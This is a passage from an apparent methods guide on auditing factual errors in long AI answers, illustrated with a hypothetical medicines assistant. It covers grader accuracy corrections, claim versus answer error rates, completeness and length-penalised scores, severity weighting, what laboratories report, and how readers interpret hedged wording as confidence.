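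These are the 95% margins for the audit, in percentage points, with 400 claims checked by experts and 1,600 by the grader alone. The last column shows a more accurate grader:

| Method | Catches 80%, passes 95% | Catches 95%, passes 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' 400 verdicts, no grader | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Average difference | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Weighted difference | 1.8 | 1.3 |

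With the weaker grader, two of the three corrections give a wider margin of error than ignoring the grader. Errors are rare, so the experts' verdicts vary little from claim to claim, and the grader's false alarms add more noise than its extra coverage removes. The third correction, the weighted difference, narrows the margin, but only as much as having experts check about 150 more claims. Having the grader check more claims would hardly help, since the margin would be 1.7 points even with an unlimited number.

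With this grader, the uncorrected rate has the narrowest margin, at 1.2 points, but its range of 7.5% to 10% doesn't include the true rate of 5%.

Chen and colleagues found the same order on real data. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and checked a tenth of the predictions against people's choices. The intervals from the sensitivity and specificity formula were about three times as wide as the weighted ones, and covered most of the range from 0 to 100%. The predictions were often little better than chance, which makes that formula especially unstable.

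The margins in the table also treat claims as independent, but errors cluster within answers. An auditor can account for this by resampling whole answers, repeating the correction each time and measuring how much the result varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this approach for a model that judged whether comments from different peer reviewers were similar. It resampled the 82 papers 10,000 times and varied the model's sensitivity and specificity each time, because they had been estimated from a small sample.

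A random subset and the weighted difference are probably the best default for an audit. The sensitivity and specificity formula is useful when the experts' sample has a different proportion of false claims from the rest, for example if half of its claims are wrong. Lee and colleagues show that the formula gives the right answer in that case, but only if the grader's chance of a mistake depends solely on whether the claim is true. That is a strong assumption, because a false claim about an obscure drug is surely harder to catch than one about aspirin.

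### Mistakes that a correction can miss or make worse

Both corrections assume the experts' verdicts are correct. Suppose 20 of the grader's 95 apparent false alarms are real errors that the experts missed. The true error rate is then 6%, but the correction still gives 5%. If OpenAI is right that its grader finds more errors than people do, correcting the grader to match people's verdicts would make the estimated error rate less accurate. Having the experts review the disputed verdicts, as in the DeepFact study, reduces this problem.

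A grader's measured accuracy can also depend on who sets the gold labels. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello compared GPT-5.2 with two annotators, who each labelled a separate sample of about 100 claims. The model agreed with the first annotator on 94% of claims and with the second on 82%. It flagged 12 claims that the second annotator accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

Model graders, like human checkers, can search badly or rely on the wrong pages. Amatya and colleagues rechecked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. The share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the models changed.

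A grader without search has only its own knowledge, which may contain the same errors as the answer. In *SAGE* (2025), GPT-3.5, now a very old model, judged 81% of its own answers to one set of questions correct when it had no evidence. With search results, it judged 64% correct, close to their 63% accuracy against an answer key. Search won't remove every shared error, since the same model still chooses the query and interprets the results. A debate between several copies of one model could have the same weakness.

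Graders may also favour their own family of models. Philipp and colleagues had nine models grade medical answers for which physicians had set the gold labels. Four of the five models that graded their own answers were 8 to 16 percentage points more generous than graders from other families. In five of six comparisons between different models in the same family, the grader was also more generous, by 4 to 12 points. However, a grader that was lenient towards every model would produce the same pattern, so the gap may not all be favouritism.

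The same graders seldom abstained from judging an answer, and seven of the nine did so on about 0.5% of answers or fewer. Physicians abstained more often as questions got harder, typically on 3% of the easiest and 14% of the hardest. A grader that is offered the verdict "not enough evidence" may therefore not use it.

A grader that doesn't favor either model can still distort a comparison if one model's answers are harder to check. Suppose two assistants that answer questions about medicines both get 5% of claims wrong. The grader catches 80% of the errors in each, but it passes 95% of assistant A's true claims and only 90% of B's, perhaps because B mentions more obscure studies. The measured error rates would be 8.75% for A and 13.5% for B. If an auditor measured the grader's accuracy only on A's answers and used those figures to correct both rates, the results would be 5% and 11.3%. The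 correction would increase the gap from 4.75 to 6.3 percentage points, even though the two assistants have the same true error rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case, using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large's grades placed it 12.7 points behind. Applying a correction shared between the two models widened that estimated deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Mistral Large was barely better than chance at judging Gemma's answers. When Fiedler used the weighted difference with a separate expert-checked sample for each model, the estimate correctly placed Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 4.8.

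On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the grader's quality did not clearly differ between them. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 9 points, while the weighted difference with separate samples put it behind by 1 point. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, before sharing any correction. For the two medicines assistants, that would mean a separate random sample of expert-checked claims from each, for a total of 800 claims instead of 400.

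## Turning verdicts into an error rate

In the medicines audit, 100 of the 2,000 checked claims are wrong, so the claim error rate is 5%. The answer error rate is the share of answers that contain at least one error. If the 100 wrong claims fall in 60 of the 200 answers, the answer error rate is 30%. The claim error rate helps a reader judge how far to trust a single sentence, but anyone who will act on a whole answer needs the answer error rate.

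### How the two rates part

Suppose each claim has the same chance *e* of being wrong, and errors are independent. An answer with *n* claims then has a chance of (1 − *e*)ⁿ of containing no errors, so

answer error rate = 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With a claim error rate of 5%, 40% of ten-claim answers and 87% of forty-claim answers contain an error. In practice, errors cluster, so the same number of errors affects fewer answers. The last column below uses the correlation of 0.1 from the earlier sample-size examples, with a beta-binomial distribution, a standard model for clustered errors:

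| Claims per answer | Answers with an error, if independent | Answers with an error, if clustered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 19% |
| 10 | 40% | 30% |
| 20 | 64% | 42% |
| 40 | 87% | 55% |

Because the amount of clustering makes so much difference, the auditor should count the faulty answers directly rather than calculate their number from the claim error rate.

The claim error rate can also be calculated in two ways, by pooling the claims from all answers or by averaging the answers' individual rates. Suppose one answer has five claims, another has 45, and each answer contains one error. Pooling gives 2 wrong claims out of 50, or 4%, while averaging the two answers' rates (20% and 2.2%) gives 11%. Researchers therefore have to state which method they used.

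A report of an answer error rate also needs to state how severe an error must be to count. If the audit contains four severe errors, each in a different answer, then 2% of answers contain a severe error, compared with 30% that contain any error.

OpenAI published both rates for GPT-5 in 2025, along with the number of correct claims. A model grader had checked answers to typical ChatGPT prompts, with web browsing switched on:

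| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

These models are long out of date, but few published results show so clearly how the measures differ. The claim error rate of o3, an earlier reasoning model, was nearly three times that of GPT-5-thinking, and its answer error rate was more than four times as high. If o3's errors had been independent, about 70% of its answers would have contained at least one. The published rate of 22% is much lower because it covers only major errors, and probably also because errors clustered in the same answers.

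The last column helps explain the improvement. GPT-5-main made 13% fewer correct claims per answer than GPT-4o, so it had fewer chances to make a major error. If GPT-4o had written answers as short as GPT-5-main's, with the same rate of major errors per claim, its answer error rate would have fallen from 20.6% to roughly 17.5%. Shorter answers could account for about a third of the difference between the two models' error rates.

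### Unresolved claims and unanswered questions

Some claims end with the verdict "not enough evidence", and the auditor has to decide where they belong in the calculation. Say the audit has 1,800 supported claims, 100 contradicted ones and 100 without enough evidence, of which 30 are apparent fabrications such as the Bergen trial:

| Treatment of the 100 unresolved claims | Calculation | Claim error rate |
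|---|---|---|
| Count them all as true | 100 / 2,000 | 5.0% |
| Leave them out | 100 / 1,900 | 5.3% |
| Count only the apparent fabrications as wrong | 130 / 2,000 | 6.5% |
| Count them all as wrong | 200 / 2,000 | 10.0% |

The answer error rate can vary even more. If 60 of 200 answers contain a contradicted claim and another 40 contain unresolved claims but no contradicted ones, the rate is between 30% and 50%.

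In real data, the error rate can vary widely depending on how unresolved claims are counted. For Niwa and colleagues' Japanese claims, excluding those that were impossible to judge, the error rate is 14% if unresolved claims count as true, 21% if they are left out, and 47% if they count as wrong.

The strictest treatment, which counts every unsupported claim as an error, partly measures how well the search finds evidence. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) had several small or older models write biographies of the 183 people in Min and colleagues' study, and labelled each claim as supported, contradicted or not supported by the pages they retrieved. Measured against Wikipedia, only 13% of GPT-4o-mini's claims were supported, compared with 58% for the 2023 version of ChatGPT on the same people. GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to be that much worse, so the search probably retrieved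 too little of the evidence. "Not supported" was the largest group for every model and subject, well ahead of "contradicted".

For most audits, the 6.5% in the third row is the most sensible headline figure, because an invented trial is an error even if nobody has denied that it took place. The auditor should publish the 5% and 10% figures beside it.

The auditor must make a similar choice about whether to count abstentions. An answer of "I don't know" contains no claims about the world, so it doesn't change the pooled claim error rate. But counting abstentions does change the share of answers that are faulty. If the assistant declined 50 of 250 questions, the 60 faulty answers are 30% of the 200 it gave and 24% of all 250 questions. In many long answers, the assistant declines only part of the question, for example by giving the ibuprofen limit and then saying it doesn't know about lithium.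 The auditor can count such an answer as given and record which part the assistant declined.

### Why a low error rate is not enough

Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are correct. If someone asks how to take ibuprofen safely and the assistant replies only that ibuprofen is a painkiller, the answer's precision is 100%. Training a model on precision alone would therefore push it towards short, obvious answers.

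Wei and colleagues, who built SAFE, proposed a score called F1@K to correct for this. It combines precision with recall, which normally means the share of the required facts that an answer contains. Nobody has a complete list of the facts that an open question requires, so F1@K uses a target number, *K*. If *S* of an answer's *n* claims are correct, then

precision = *S* / *n*

recall = *S* / *K*, up to a maximum of 1

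F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

When *K* = 40, an answer with ten claims, all correct, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so it scores 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. An answer with 40 claims, 36 of them correct, has a precision and a recall of 0.90, so it scores 0.90. An answer with no correct claims scores zero, and so does an abstention.

The result depends heavily on *K*. With a target of 10, the short answer scores 1.00 and the long one 0.95, so the order reverses. *Long-form factuality in large language models*, the 2024 paper that introduced SAFE, used the median number of facts that the tested models produced as one target. Jafari and colleagues object that models' behaviour cannot determine how much a good answer should contain, since that depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants. A question about the daily limit for ibuprofen needs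 one number and a few warnings, and an answer with only those would score poorly against a target of 40.

F1@K can also reward guessing, which is a bad incentive in medical answers. Until an answer reaches *K* correct claims, the formula simplifies to 2*S* / (*n* + *K*). Adding a claim then raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being correct is more than half the current score. For the ten-claim answer, which scores 0.40, any guess with more than a 20% chance of being correct would raise the expected score.

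### Comparing an answer with what it should contain

A better way to measure recall is to list the necessary facts beforehand. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) defines recall as the share of these facts that the answer covers. Matching the facts to the answer can be hard. In the paper's example, the list of European film directors includes Federico Fellini and Ingmar Bergman, and the answer mentions "Il Maestro", Fellini's nickname, and Bergman's son. Comparing names would miss Fellini and wrongly count Bergman as covered. The system looks for similar wording, then for similar meaning, and has a language model confirm that a possible match covers the fact.

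The facts on the list also differ in importance. Jafari and colleagues had a model give each fact two ratings from 1 to 5, one for relevance to the question and one for importance to the subject. They rescaled each rating to run from 0 to 1 and added the two to get the fact's weight. Weighted recall is the total weight of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total weight of all the facts on the list.

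Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks how much ibuprofen is safe:

| Fact | Relevance | Importance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| The limit without a prescription is 1,200 mg a day | 4 | 4 | 1.50 |
| Ibuprofen relieves pain and fever | 2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Boots developed ibuprofen | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |

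An answer with everything except the warning has a plain recall of 75% and a weighted recall of 2.5 / 4.5, or 56%. An answer with only the warning and the limit has a plain recall of 50% but a weighted recall of 78%, so weighted recall ranks this safer answer higher.

Accounting for importance can improve precision scores too. Wanner and colleagues had a model label each claim as vital, okay or less important to the question. On questions with a single correct answer, falsifying the key fact lowered precision among the vital claims from 73% to 49%, while FActScore fell by 6 points. Flagging every answer with at least one unsupported vital claim caught 90% of the falsified answers, but it also flagged 45% of the originals, some of which presumably contained real errors.

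*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) presents GAMUT, the most detailed recent test of completeness, which was built at Meta. It has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses, such as what a dish is and how to prepare it. Each question has about 15 checks, which a language model drafted and people revised. Some checks can be met with different facts. If seven dishes would be equally good examples, the main check may be that the answer names at least two of them. Other checks test whether steps are in the right order.

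The checks belong to three tiers: critical to the answer (60% of the score), valuable (30%) and background (10%). A fully met check earns 1 point, a partly met one 0.5, a missing one 0 and a contradicted one −2. The score for a tier is the sum of these points divided by the number of checks, with each contradicted check counted twice in the divisor. A contradiction therefore lowers the score more than an omission. If an answer meets six of a tier's ten checks and omits the other four, it scores 60% for that tier. If it contradicts one of those four instead, it scores (6 − 2) / (6 + 3 + 2), or 36%.

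Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models, at 58.7%. Its answers left out the content of 29% of the checks and contradicted 4%. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted the fewest checks, 2.6%, but left out 39% and scored 53.1%. An audit that counted only false claims might well have ranked Claude above Gemini.

Some of the shortfall comes from failing to recognise what is in the photographs rather than from incomplete answers. Gemini's score rose to 73.7% when Chen and colleagues replaced the photographs with the names of the things in them. Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the questions and the checks, and Gemini models took the top two places. The ranking was the same when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, so bias in the judging does not explain Gemini's lead, but the checks may still favour facts that Gemini tends to mention.

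GAMUT cannot replace a claim error rate because it scores an answer only against the listed checks. An invented trial that contradicts none of them does not lower the score.

### Whether these scores reward length

A model can raise its completeness score by writing more. F1@K caps recall, but with *K* = 40, an answer with 60 correct claims and 20 wrong ones still scores 0.86, while an answer with 20 claims, all correct, scores 0.67, even though a reader might reasonably prefer the second.

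However, longer answers do not always cover much more. On LongFact questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made roughly eight claims for every fact on Jafari and colleagues' list and covered 44% of the facts, while GPT-4o-mini made roughly five and covered 43%. Gemini also had the lowest precision of the six models.

One reply to the objection is to subtract points for length. HealthBench is a set of health conversations that OpenAI scores against criteria written by experts. In its recent system cards, OpenAI leaves the scores of 2,000-character answers unchanged, deducts 2.99 points (out of 100) for every additional 500 characters, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. For HealthBench Professional, a version about clinicians' work, the deduction is 1.47 points. These are the HealthBench results for three models:

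| Model | Average length in characters | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.5 falls from first place to last when scores are adjusted for length. The adjustment stops models from gaining by padding their answers, but it treats all text alike, so it penalizes a 500-character warning about combining ibuprofen with warfarin as much as 500 characters of pleasantries. It also treats about 2,000 characters as a suitable length for every question. OpenAI also publishes the unadjusted scores and the lengths, so readers who dislike the penalty can ignore it.

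### Weighing minor errors against critical ones

Error rates count an invented textbook and a tenfold overdose of digoxin equally. A severity-weighted score multiplies the number of errors at each level by a weight and adds the results. People who assess translations often give a minor error a weight of 1 and a critical one a weight of 25. With the same weights, two assistants might compare like this:

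| Per 1,000 claims | Minor errors | Critical errors | All errors | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 40 | 2 | 42 | 40 + (2 × 25) = 90 |
| Assistant B | 10 | 8 | 18 | 10 + (8 × 25) = 210 |

Assistant B makes fewer than half as many errors as A but has the worse score. If a critical error has weight *w*, A scores 40 + 2*w* and B scores 10 + 8*w*, which are equal at *w* = 5. People who think a critical error is more than five times as bad as a minor one should therefore prefer A, even if they don't agree that the weight should be exactly 25.

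Heavy weights also increase the effect of chance. If the auditor checked 1,000 claims from each assistant, the 120-point difference would have a margin of error of about 156 points, even if errors were independent. The auditor would need to check considerably more claims before recommending A.

Wanner and colleagues don't specify where such weights should come from, but suggest that they should reflect users' preferences and may depend on the type of question. For medicines, the obvious people to ask are pharmacists, doctors and patients. The developer has an interest in the result, so it should not choose the weights alone, and nobody should choose them after seeing the scores. A useful question is how many minor errors someone would accept to prevent one critical error. A pharmacist may answer that no number of invented textbooks is as bad as one fatal dose. In that case, a maximum rate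 for critical errors makes more sense than a weight.

### What the laboratories publish

OpenAI's published factuality results have become harder to interpret since GPT-5. The system card for GPT-6 Astra covers errors on user-flagged conversations but gives neither a claim error rate nor a count of correct claims, so readers cannot tell whether Astra gave more correct information or simply wrote less. OpenAI already publishes answer lengths for HealthBench and could do the same here. Two OpenAI cards from October 2026, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, also have a section on flagged conversations.

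In its 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic used short factual questions and divided the answers into correct, incorrect and unsure. The three shares show whether a model makes fewer errors because it answers more questions correctly or because it declines more often. But these questions have definite answers, so the results do not show how many false claims the model makes in a long explanation.

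A headline hallucination rate can change after publication. Forlini (2026) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI's announcement of Astra on 3 September first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that afternoon the figures were 2% and 9.4%, and by the following evening they were back to the original values. The temporary figures put Astra's hallucination rate 79% below Sol's, compared with 66% in the original announcement.

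OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the model version, the set-up and the run. Noise of that size is as large as a rate of 4.2%. An engineer at Snorkel AI, an evaluation company, thought such late changes were normal but wanted companies to explain what had changed. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, criticised the system card for giving "barely any details about the evaluation" and omitting even the number of test items.

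If the rate is a share of answers and each run used fewer than about 475 answers, two runs of the same model could differ by 2.2 points through chance alone. With several thousand answers, a gap that large would very probably mean that something in the set-up had changed. Both figures then returned to exactly their original values, which suggests that OpenAI restored the earlier results rather than running the test a third time.

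### What a report must state

A reader should be able to recalculate the main figures from the report. For that, it has to include:

- the definition of hallucination, and whether errors that come with a hedge count
- the exact model version, the dates of the answers, the settings, and whether the auditor used the public product or an API
- the source of the questions, and the numbers of questions, answers and claims
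- the rule for what counts as one claim, and the average number of claims per answer
- who or what checked the claims, how accurate those checkers proved to be, and any correction to the rate
- the number of claims with each verdict, with apparent fabrications and disputed claims listed separately
- the claim error rate, its denominator, and whether it is pooled or averaged over answers
- the answer error rate for any error and for severe errors
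- the number of full abstentions, and whether the rates include them
- the number of correct claims per answer, a completeness score if there is one, and the average length
- the number of errors at each level of severity, and any weights, with who chose them and when
- margins of error that allow for errors clustering within answers
- every change to a published figure, with the date and the reason

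## Reading how confident an answer sounds

An error rate shows how often the medicines assistant is wrong, but not whether readers had any warning. To check whether its answers express doubt about the claims that are wrong, an auditor first has to assign a confidence level to each claim.

The auditor can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, have people rate how certain the wording sounds, or use a mapper, a model trained on such ratings to predict how people would rate the wording. Ordinary users never see the requested percentage. A human rating measures the impression the text gives a reader. A mapper only estimates that impression, and it inherits any faults in the ratings it learned from.

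### Asking for a number

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 papers on how language models express doubt. Most of the papers used only numbers, which are easy to collect and analyse.

The percentages models give for their confidence can look more precise than they are. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 small and medium-sized open models on multiple-choice questions. When asked for a percentage, the models favoured multiples of five. People round in the same way, and listeners usually take "50%" as approximate and "52%" as exact. The models also sometimes gave less than 25% confidence in an option they had picked from four, even though a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

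Asking about confidence can also change the answer. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compares several models' answers to short factual questions with and without an instruction to hedge when uncertain. With the instruction, the average gap between how confident Claude Sonnet 4 sounded and how often it was right fell from 54 percentage points to 20, while GPT-5's gap stayed at about 47. Both models are now old, but the difference between them suggests that an auditor can't predict what such an instruction will do. The auditor should therefore leave it out if the public uses the assistant without it.

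Asking a model to hedge can even make the probabilities it assigns to its possible answers less accurate. In Terranova and colleagues' tests, these probabilities were off by 11 points on average under a plain prompt and by 28 points when the model also had to describe its confidence in words. The longer prompt included five examples, which may explain part of the change.

It is therefore safer to collect the answer under normal conditions, then ask in a separate conversation for the percentage chance that each claim is true, so that the request can't alter the answer. But the model is then rating a statement it reads, and that rating may differ from its confidence when it wrote the answer. The auditor can also ask, in another conversation, how likely the claim is to be false. If the two percentages don't add up to roughly 100, neither deserves much trust.

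### Four claims in one paragraph

Suppose someone who takes simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, asks about grapefruit juice. The assistant replies:

> Simvastatin works by blocking an enzyme in the liver. Grapefruit juice probably raises its level in the blood, and that can damage the muscles. I think pravastatin is less affected, though it might be worth asking your pharmacist. This answer may contain errors.

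The auditor has four claims to check and has to decide which hedges apply to each. One test is to split the sentence and see whether the meaning stays the same. "Grapefruit juice probably raises the level of simvastatin. A raised level can damage the muscles" means the same as the original, so "probably" applies only to the rise. If the assistant had written that the juice "probably raises the level and damages the muscles", the hedge would apply to both effects.

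Here "can" means that the damage happens to some people, and the assistant states this without doubt, so the word isn't a hedge. "May" is harder to classify, because "simvastatin may cause muscle pain" could mean that some patients get muscle pain from it or that nobody is sure whether anyone does. A rater can try adding "in some patients". If the meaning stays the same, "may" describes how often something happens and is part of the claim.

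"Might be worth asking" softens advice. People often hedge to be polite, as in Ulmer and colleagues' example, "you might have misunderstood this paragraph". Some readers will still take the suggestion to ask a pharmacist as a sign of doubt about pravastatin, so raters should see the whole answer with the claim highlighted.

The fact-checkers need the claim without its hedge. Otherwise they might accept "grapefruit juice probably raises the level" even if the juice had no effect, because the assistant only called it probable.

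The three methods might give these results:

| Claim | Words of doubt | Model's number | Middle half of ten human ratings | Mapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simvastatin blocks an enzyme in the liver | None | 99% | 92–100% | 95% |
| Grapefruit juice raises the level of simvastatin in the blood | "probably" | 97% | 65–80% | 72% |
| A raised level can damage the muscles | None | 96% | 85–98% | 74% |
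| Grapefruit juice affects pravastatin less | "I think" | 88% | 50–75% | 63% |

The model gives 97% to a claim it described as only probable, so the text conveys more doubt than the number does. An auditor who used only the requested numbers would miss this. The mapper's 74% for muscle damage is probably a mistake, because the mapper received the whole sentence and applied "probably" to both halves. Giving it each claim with only its own hedge would fix that, but someone must first work out which claim each hedge applies to. The training data for published mappers contains few such cases, because each phrase in it expresses doubt about a single short answer.

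### Flat statements and general disclaimers

Most claims are stated without a hedge. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. The confidence score assigned to unhedged statements can therefore determine the overall result of an audit.

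Listeners know that people often say things flatly without being completely sure of them, so the simplest rule, scoring every flat statement as 100%, can overstate the confidence an answer conveys. Suppose 1,800 of the 2,000 claims in the medicines audit are flat, and 95% of those are true. The assistant looks overconfident by 5 points on these claims if they are scored at 100%, but underconfident by 5 points if raters think flat statements convey 90% confidence on average and that figure is used instead.

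The auditor should therefore have people rate some flat statements along with the hedged ones, use their average rating for the flat ones, and also publish the result with flat statements counted as 100% confident. Reporting the error rate among flat statements separately also helps, since that rate doesn't depend on the confidence scale.

The closing line, "This answer may contain errors", should not lower the rating of any claim. If the assistant adds it to every answer, it doesn't help the reader tell true claims from false ones. A reader can also believe the disclaimer and still be confident in every claim, since a long answer can easily contain an error even if each claim is 95% likely to be true.

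A specific warning, such as "I'm not sure about the doses above," identifies which claims to doubt. The auditor should apply it to every dose in the answer, even those several paragraphs earlier.

### How much readers disagree

Readers don't agree on what percentages words like "probably" and "possibly" stand for. In the research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

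Tao and colleagues built a much larger collection of phrases. They had four models answer 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, from certainty to a refusal to answer. They sampled 10,000 of the 40,000 resulting sentences and paid five people to score each from 0 to 100 for how confident it sounded, which gave 50,000 ratings. They rejected workers whose scores on a few test sentences were far from those of trained raters.

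They then identified workers who had followed the instruction to give refusals a score of zero, and calculated the average and standard deviation of those workers' ratings at each level. They discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from that average, and then every sentence with fewer than three ratings left. Only 12,762 ratings and 1,622 sentences remained.

If all the workers had rated like the reliable ones, and the ratings had followed a bell curve, about two-thirds would have passed the filter, but only a quarter did. Carelessness explains some of the loss, since just 11 sentences at the refusal level remained. But the filter can't distinguish a careless worker from a careful one who reads "I believe" unusually strongly or weakly. So the dataset is useful for finding a typical reading of a phrase, but it understates how much readers differ.

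The cuts also left few examples of confident wording. The models' "high confidence" sentences were mostly flat statements with no hint of doubt, such as one that gave Ken Noda's age at a White House performance. The sample should have included about 2,000 of these sentences, but only 64 remained, compared with 988 at the moderate level. The dataset is therefore weakest for flat statements, the kind an auditor will meet most often.

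Tao and colleagues used the average rating of each sentence as its correct score, but they acknowledge that this is a compromise. In their example, 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". They suggest that a distribution of readings might represent a hedge more faithfully than an average.

Terranova and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write 80 answers with different degrees of confidence in each of seven languages: English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. Ten native speakers of each language gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to place on its answer, judging only by the phrasing. The instructions gave 60 to 90 as an example range for "I am quite sure the answer is A". After the researchers removed raters who failed attention checks, seven to ten remained per language.

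Even a single rater's range was wide, averaging 23 points in English and 29 in Hindi. The researchers fitted a curve (a beta distribution) to the ranges for each phrase, choosing its shape so that each rater's range would contain as much of the curve as possible. A wide curve means that the phrase is vague or that people read it differently.

For about 11% of the phrases, the raters' ranges fell into two groups with a gap between them. Most of the English cases came from one unusual rater, but three phrases, including "I guess d" and "There's a chance this is correct", divided people more evenly. In Japanese, a quarter of the phrases had such a gap. Some of these contained a double hedge, such as "I can't assert it, but it may be a", which some raters took to mean almost no confidence and others moderate doubt.

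An average is especially misleading for phrases like these. If half the readers take a phrase to mean 20% and half take it to mean 80%, the average is 50%, which nobody took it to mean. A beta distribution doesn't solve this problem, because it can't have two peaks except at 0 and 100%. The auditor should keep the individual ratings as well as the fitted curve. The auditor can then divide a claim among several confidence levels when testing calibration, instead of forcing it into one.

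Ratings also differed between languages. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the least confident phrases higher than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers rated the most confident ones lower. Terranova and colleagues attribute these differences to culture and language. However, GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases separately for each language, so its low-confidence phrases may have been more confident in Italian than in English. With at most ten raters per language, a few unusual raters could also have shifted the averages. The results are still a good reason not to apply an English scale to Italian answers.

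### What readers respond to besides the hedge

How people interpret a hedge depends partly on what the claim is about. In one experiment that Ulmer and colleagues describe, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. Similarly, readers could take "possibly" to mean a higher probability before "liver failure" than before "a dry mouth" in an answer about a medicine's side effects.

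Terranova and colleagues largely avoided this effect because their phrases referred to answers by letter, as in "I can say with certainty that it's b". This isolates the effect of the hedge, but readers of a medicines assistant see the hedge and the danger together. An auditor who wants to know what those readers understand should have people rate the assistant's actual answers.

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people were more likely to trust a chatbot if it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong", according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Liao and Sundar also found that tools for verifying the information could make users more sceptical.

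A chatty answer and a curt one could therefore contain the same hedges and still differ in how many people believe them, so raters need a precise question. "How sure does the assistant sound that this is true?" measures the wording, while answers to "How likely is this to be true?" also depend on the rater's own knowledge and trust in the assistant. If the auditor wants to measure belief too, they should ask about it separately, preferably with different raters.

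### Checking the ratings

People who rate wording should not know the fact-checkers' verdicts. A rater who knows that a claim is false may read "I think" as a fair warning, or find a flat statement more arrogant than it is. Pharmacists will recognise many false claims without being told, so members of the public are better raters, and they are also more like the assistant's users. The auditor can check for this bias by comparing scores for the same hedge on true and false claims. If "probably" averages 75% on true claims and 60% on false ones, the raters' knowledge of the subject may be affecting their scores. Replacing the drug names with invented ones in some answers would help to show whether it is.

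Several people should rate each hedged claim. If their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of five ratings has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, and the average of ten about 9. The version of Krippendorff's alpha for numerical ratings counts 60 against 65 as a smaller disagreement than 10 against 90. The auditor should calculate agreement separately for hedged claims, because raters may give nearly all flat statements similar scores, which would hide disagreement about the hedged ones.

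Careless raters are a problem, but removing everyone whose scores are far from the average makes agreement look better than it is. Repeating a few phrases later in the survey is a fairer test for carelessness, since a careful person with an unusual reading of "possibly" should give it a similar score both times.

A mapper needs testing on phrases it did not see in training. On new sentences, Tao and colleagues' mapper had a typical error of about 7 points, compared with nearly 14 for GPT-5 when simply asked to score them. These are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large mistakes. The mapper also scored a set of answers in about a second, while GPT-5 took 11 minutes. But the test used only sentences that had passed the filter, so they were the easiest to agree on, and 61% came from the moderate level.

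Terranova and colleagues' best mapper scores a new phrase by averaging the scores of the most similar rated phrases. Its typical error was 10 points, compared with 24 for a language model they trained for the task. However, a single model wrote all the phrases, and some test phrases may have closely resembled the training phrases.

Neither result shows how well a mapper would work on long answers about medicines. Before relying on one, the auditor could take 100 hedged claims and 50 flat ones from the assistant's answers, have ten people rate how confident each sounds, and compare their average ratings with the mapper's scores. The auditor should report the errors for flat and hedged claims separately, because a mapper that scores flat claims 10 points too low could make an overconfident assistant look well calibrated, even if it scores every hedged claim correctly.

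## Testing whether confidence matches accuracy

Once each claim has a verdict and a confidence level, the auditor can check whether claims worded more confidently are more often true. The medicines audit is a weak test because 95% of its claims are true, leaving few errors to compare across confidence levels. Suppose the auditor asks harder questions, about rare drugs and unusual combinations, and sorts 1,000 claims into three confidence levels based on their wording.

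### The reliability table and three scores

A reliability table groups the claims by confidence and compares each level with the share of claims that are true:

| Confidence | Claims | True claims | Share true | Gap |
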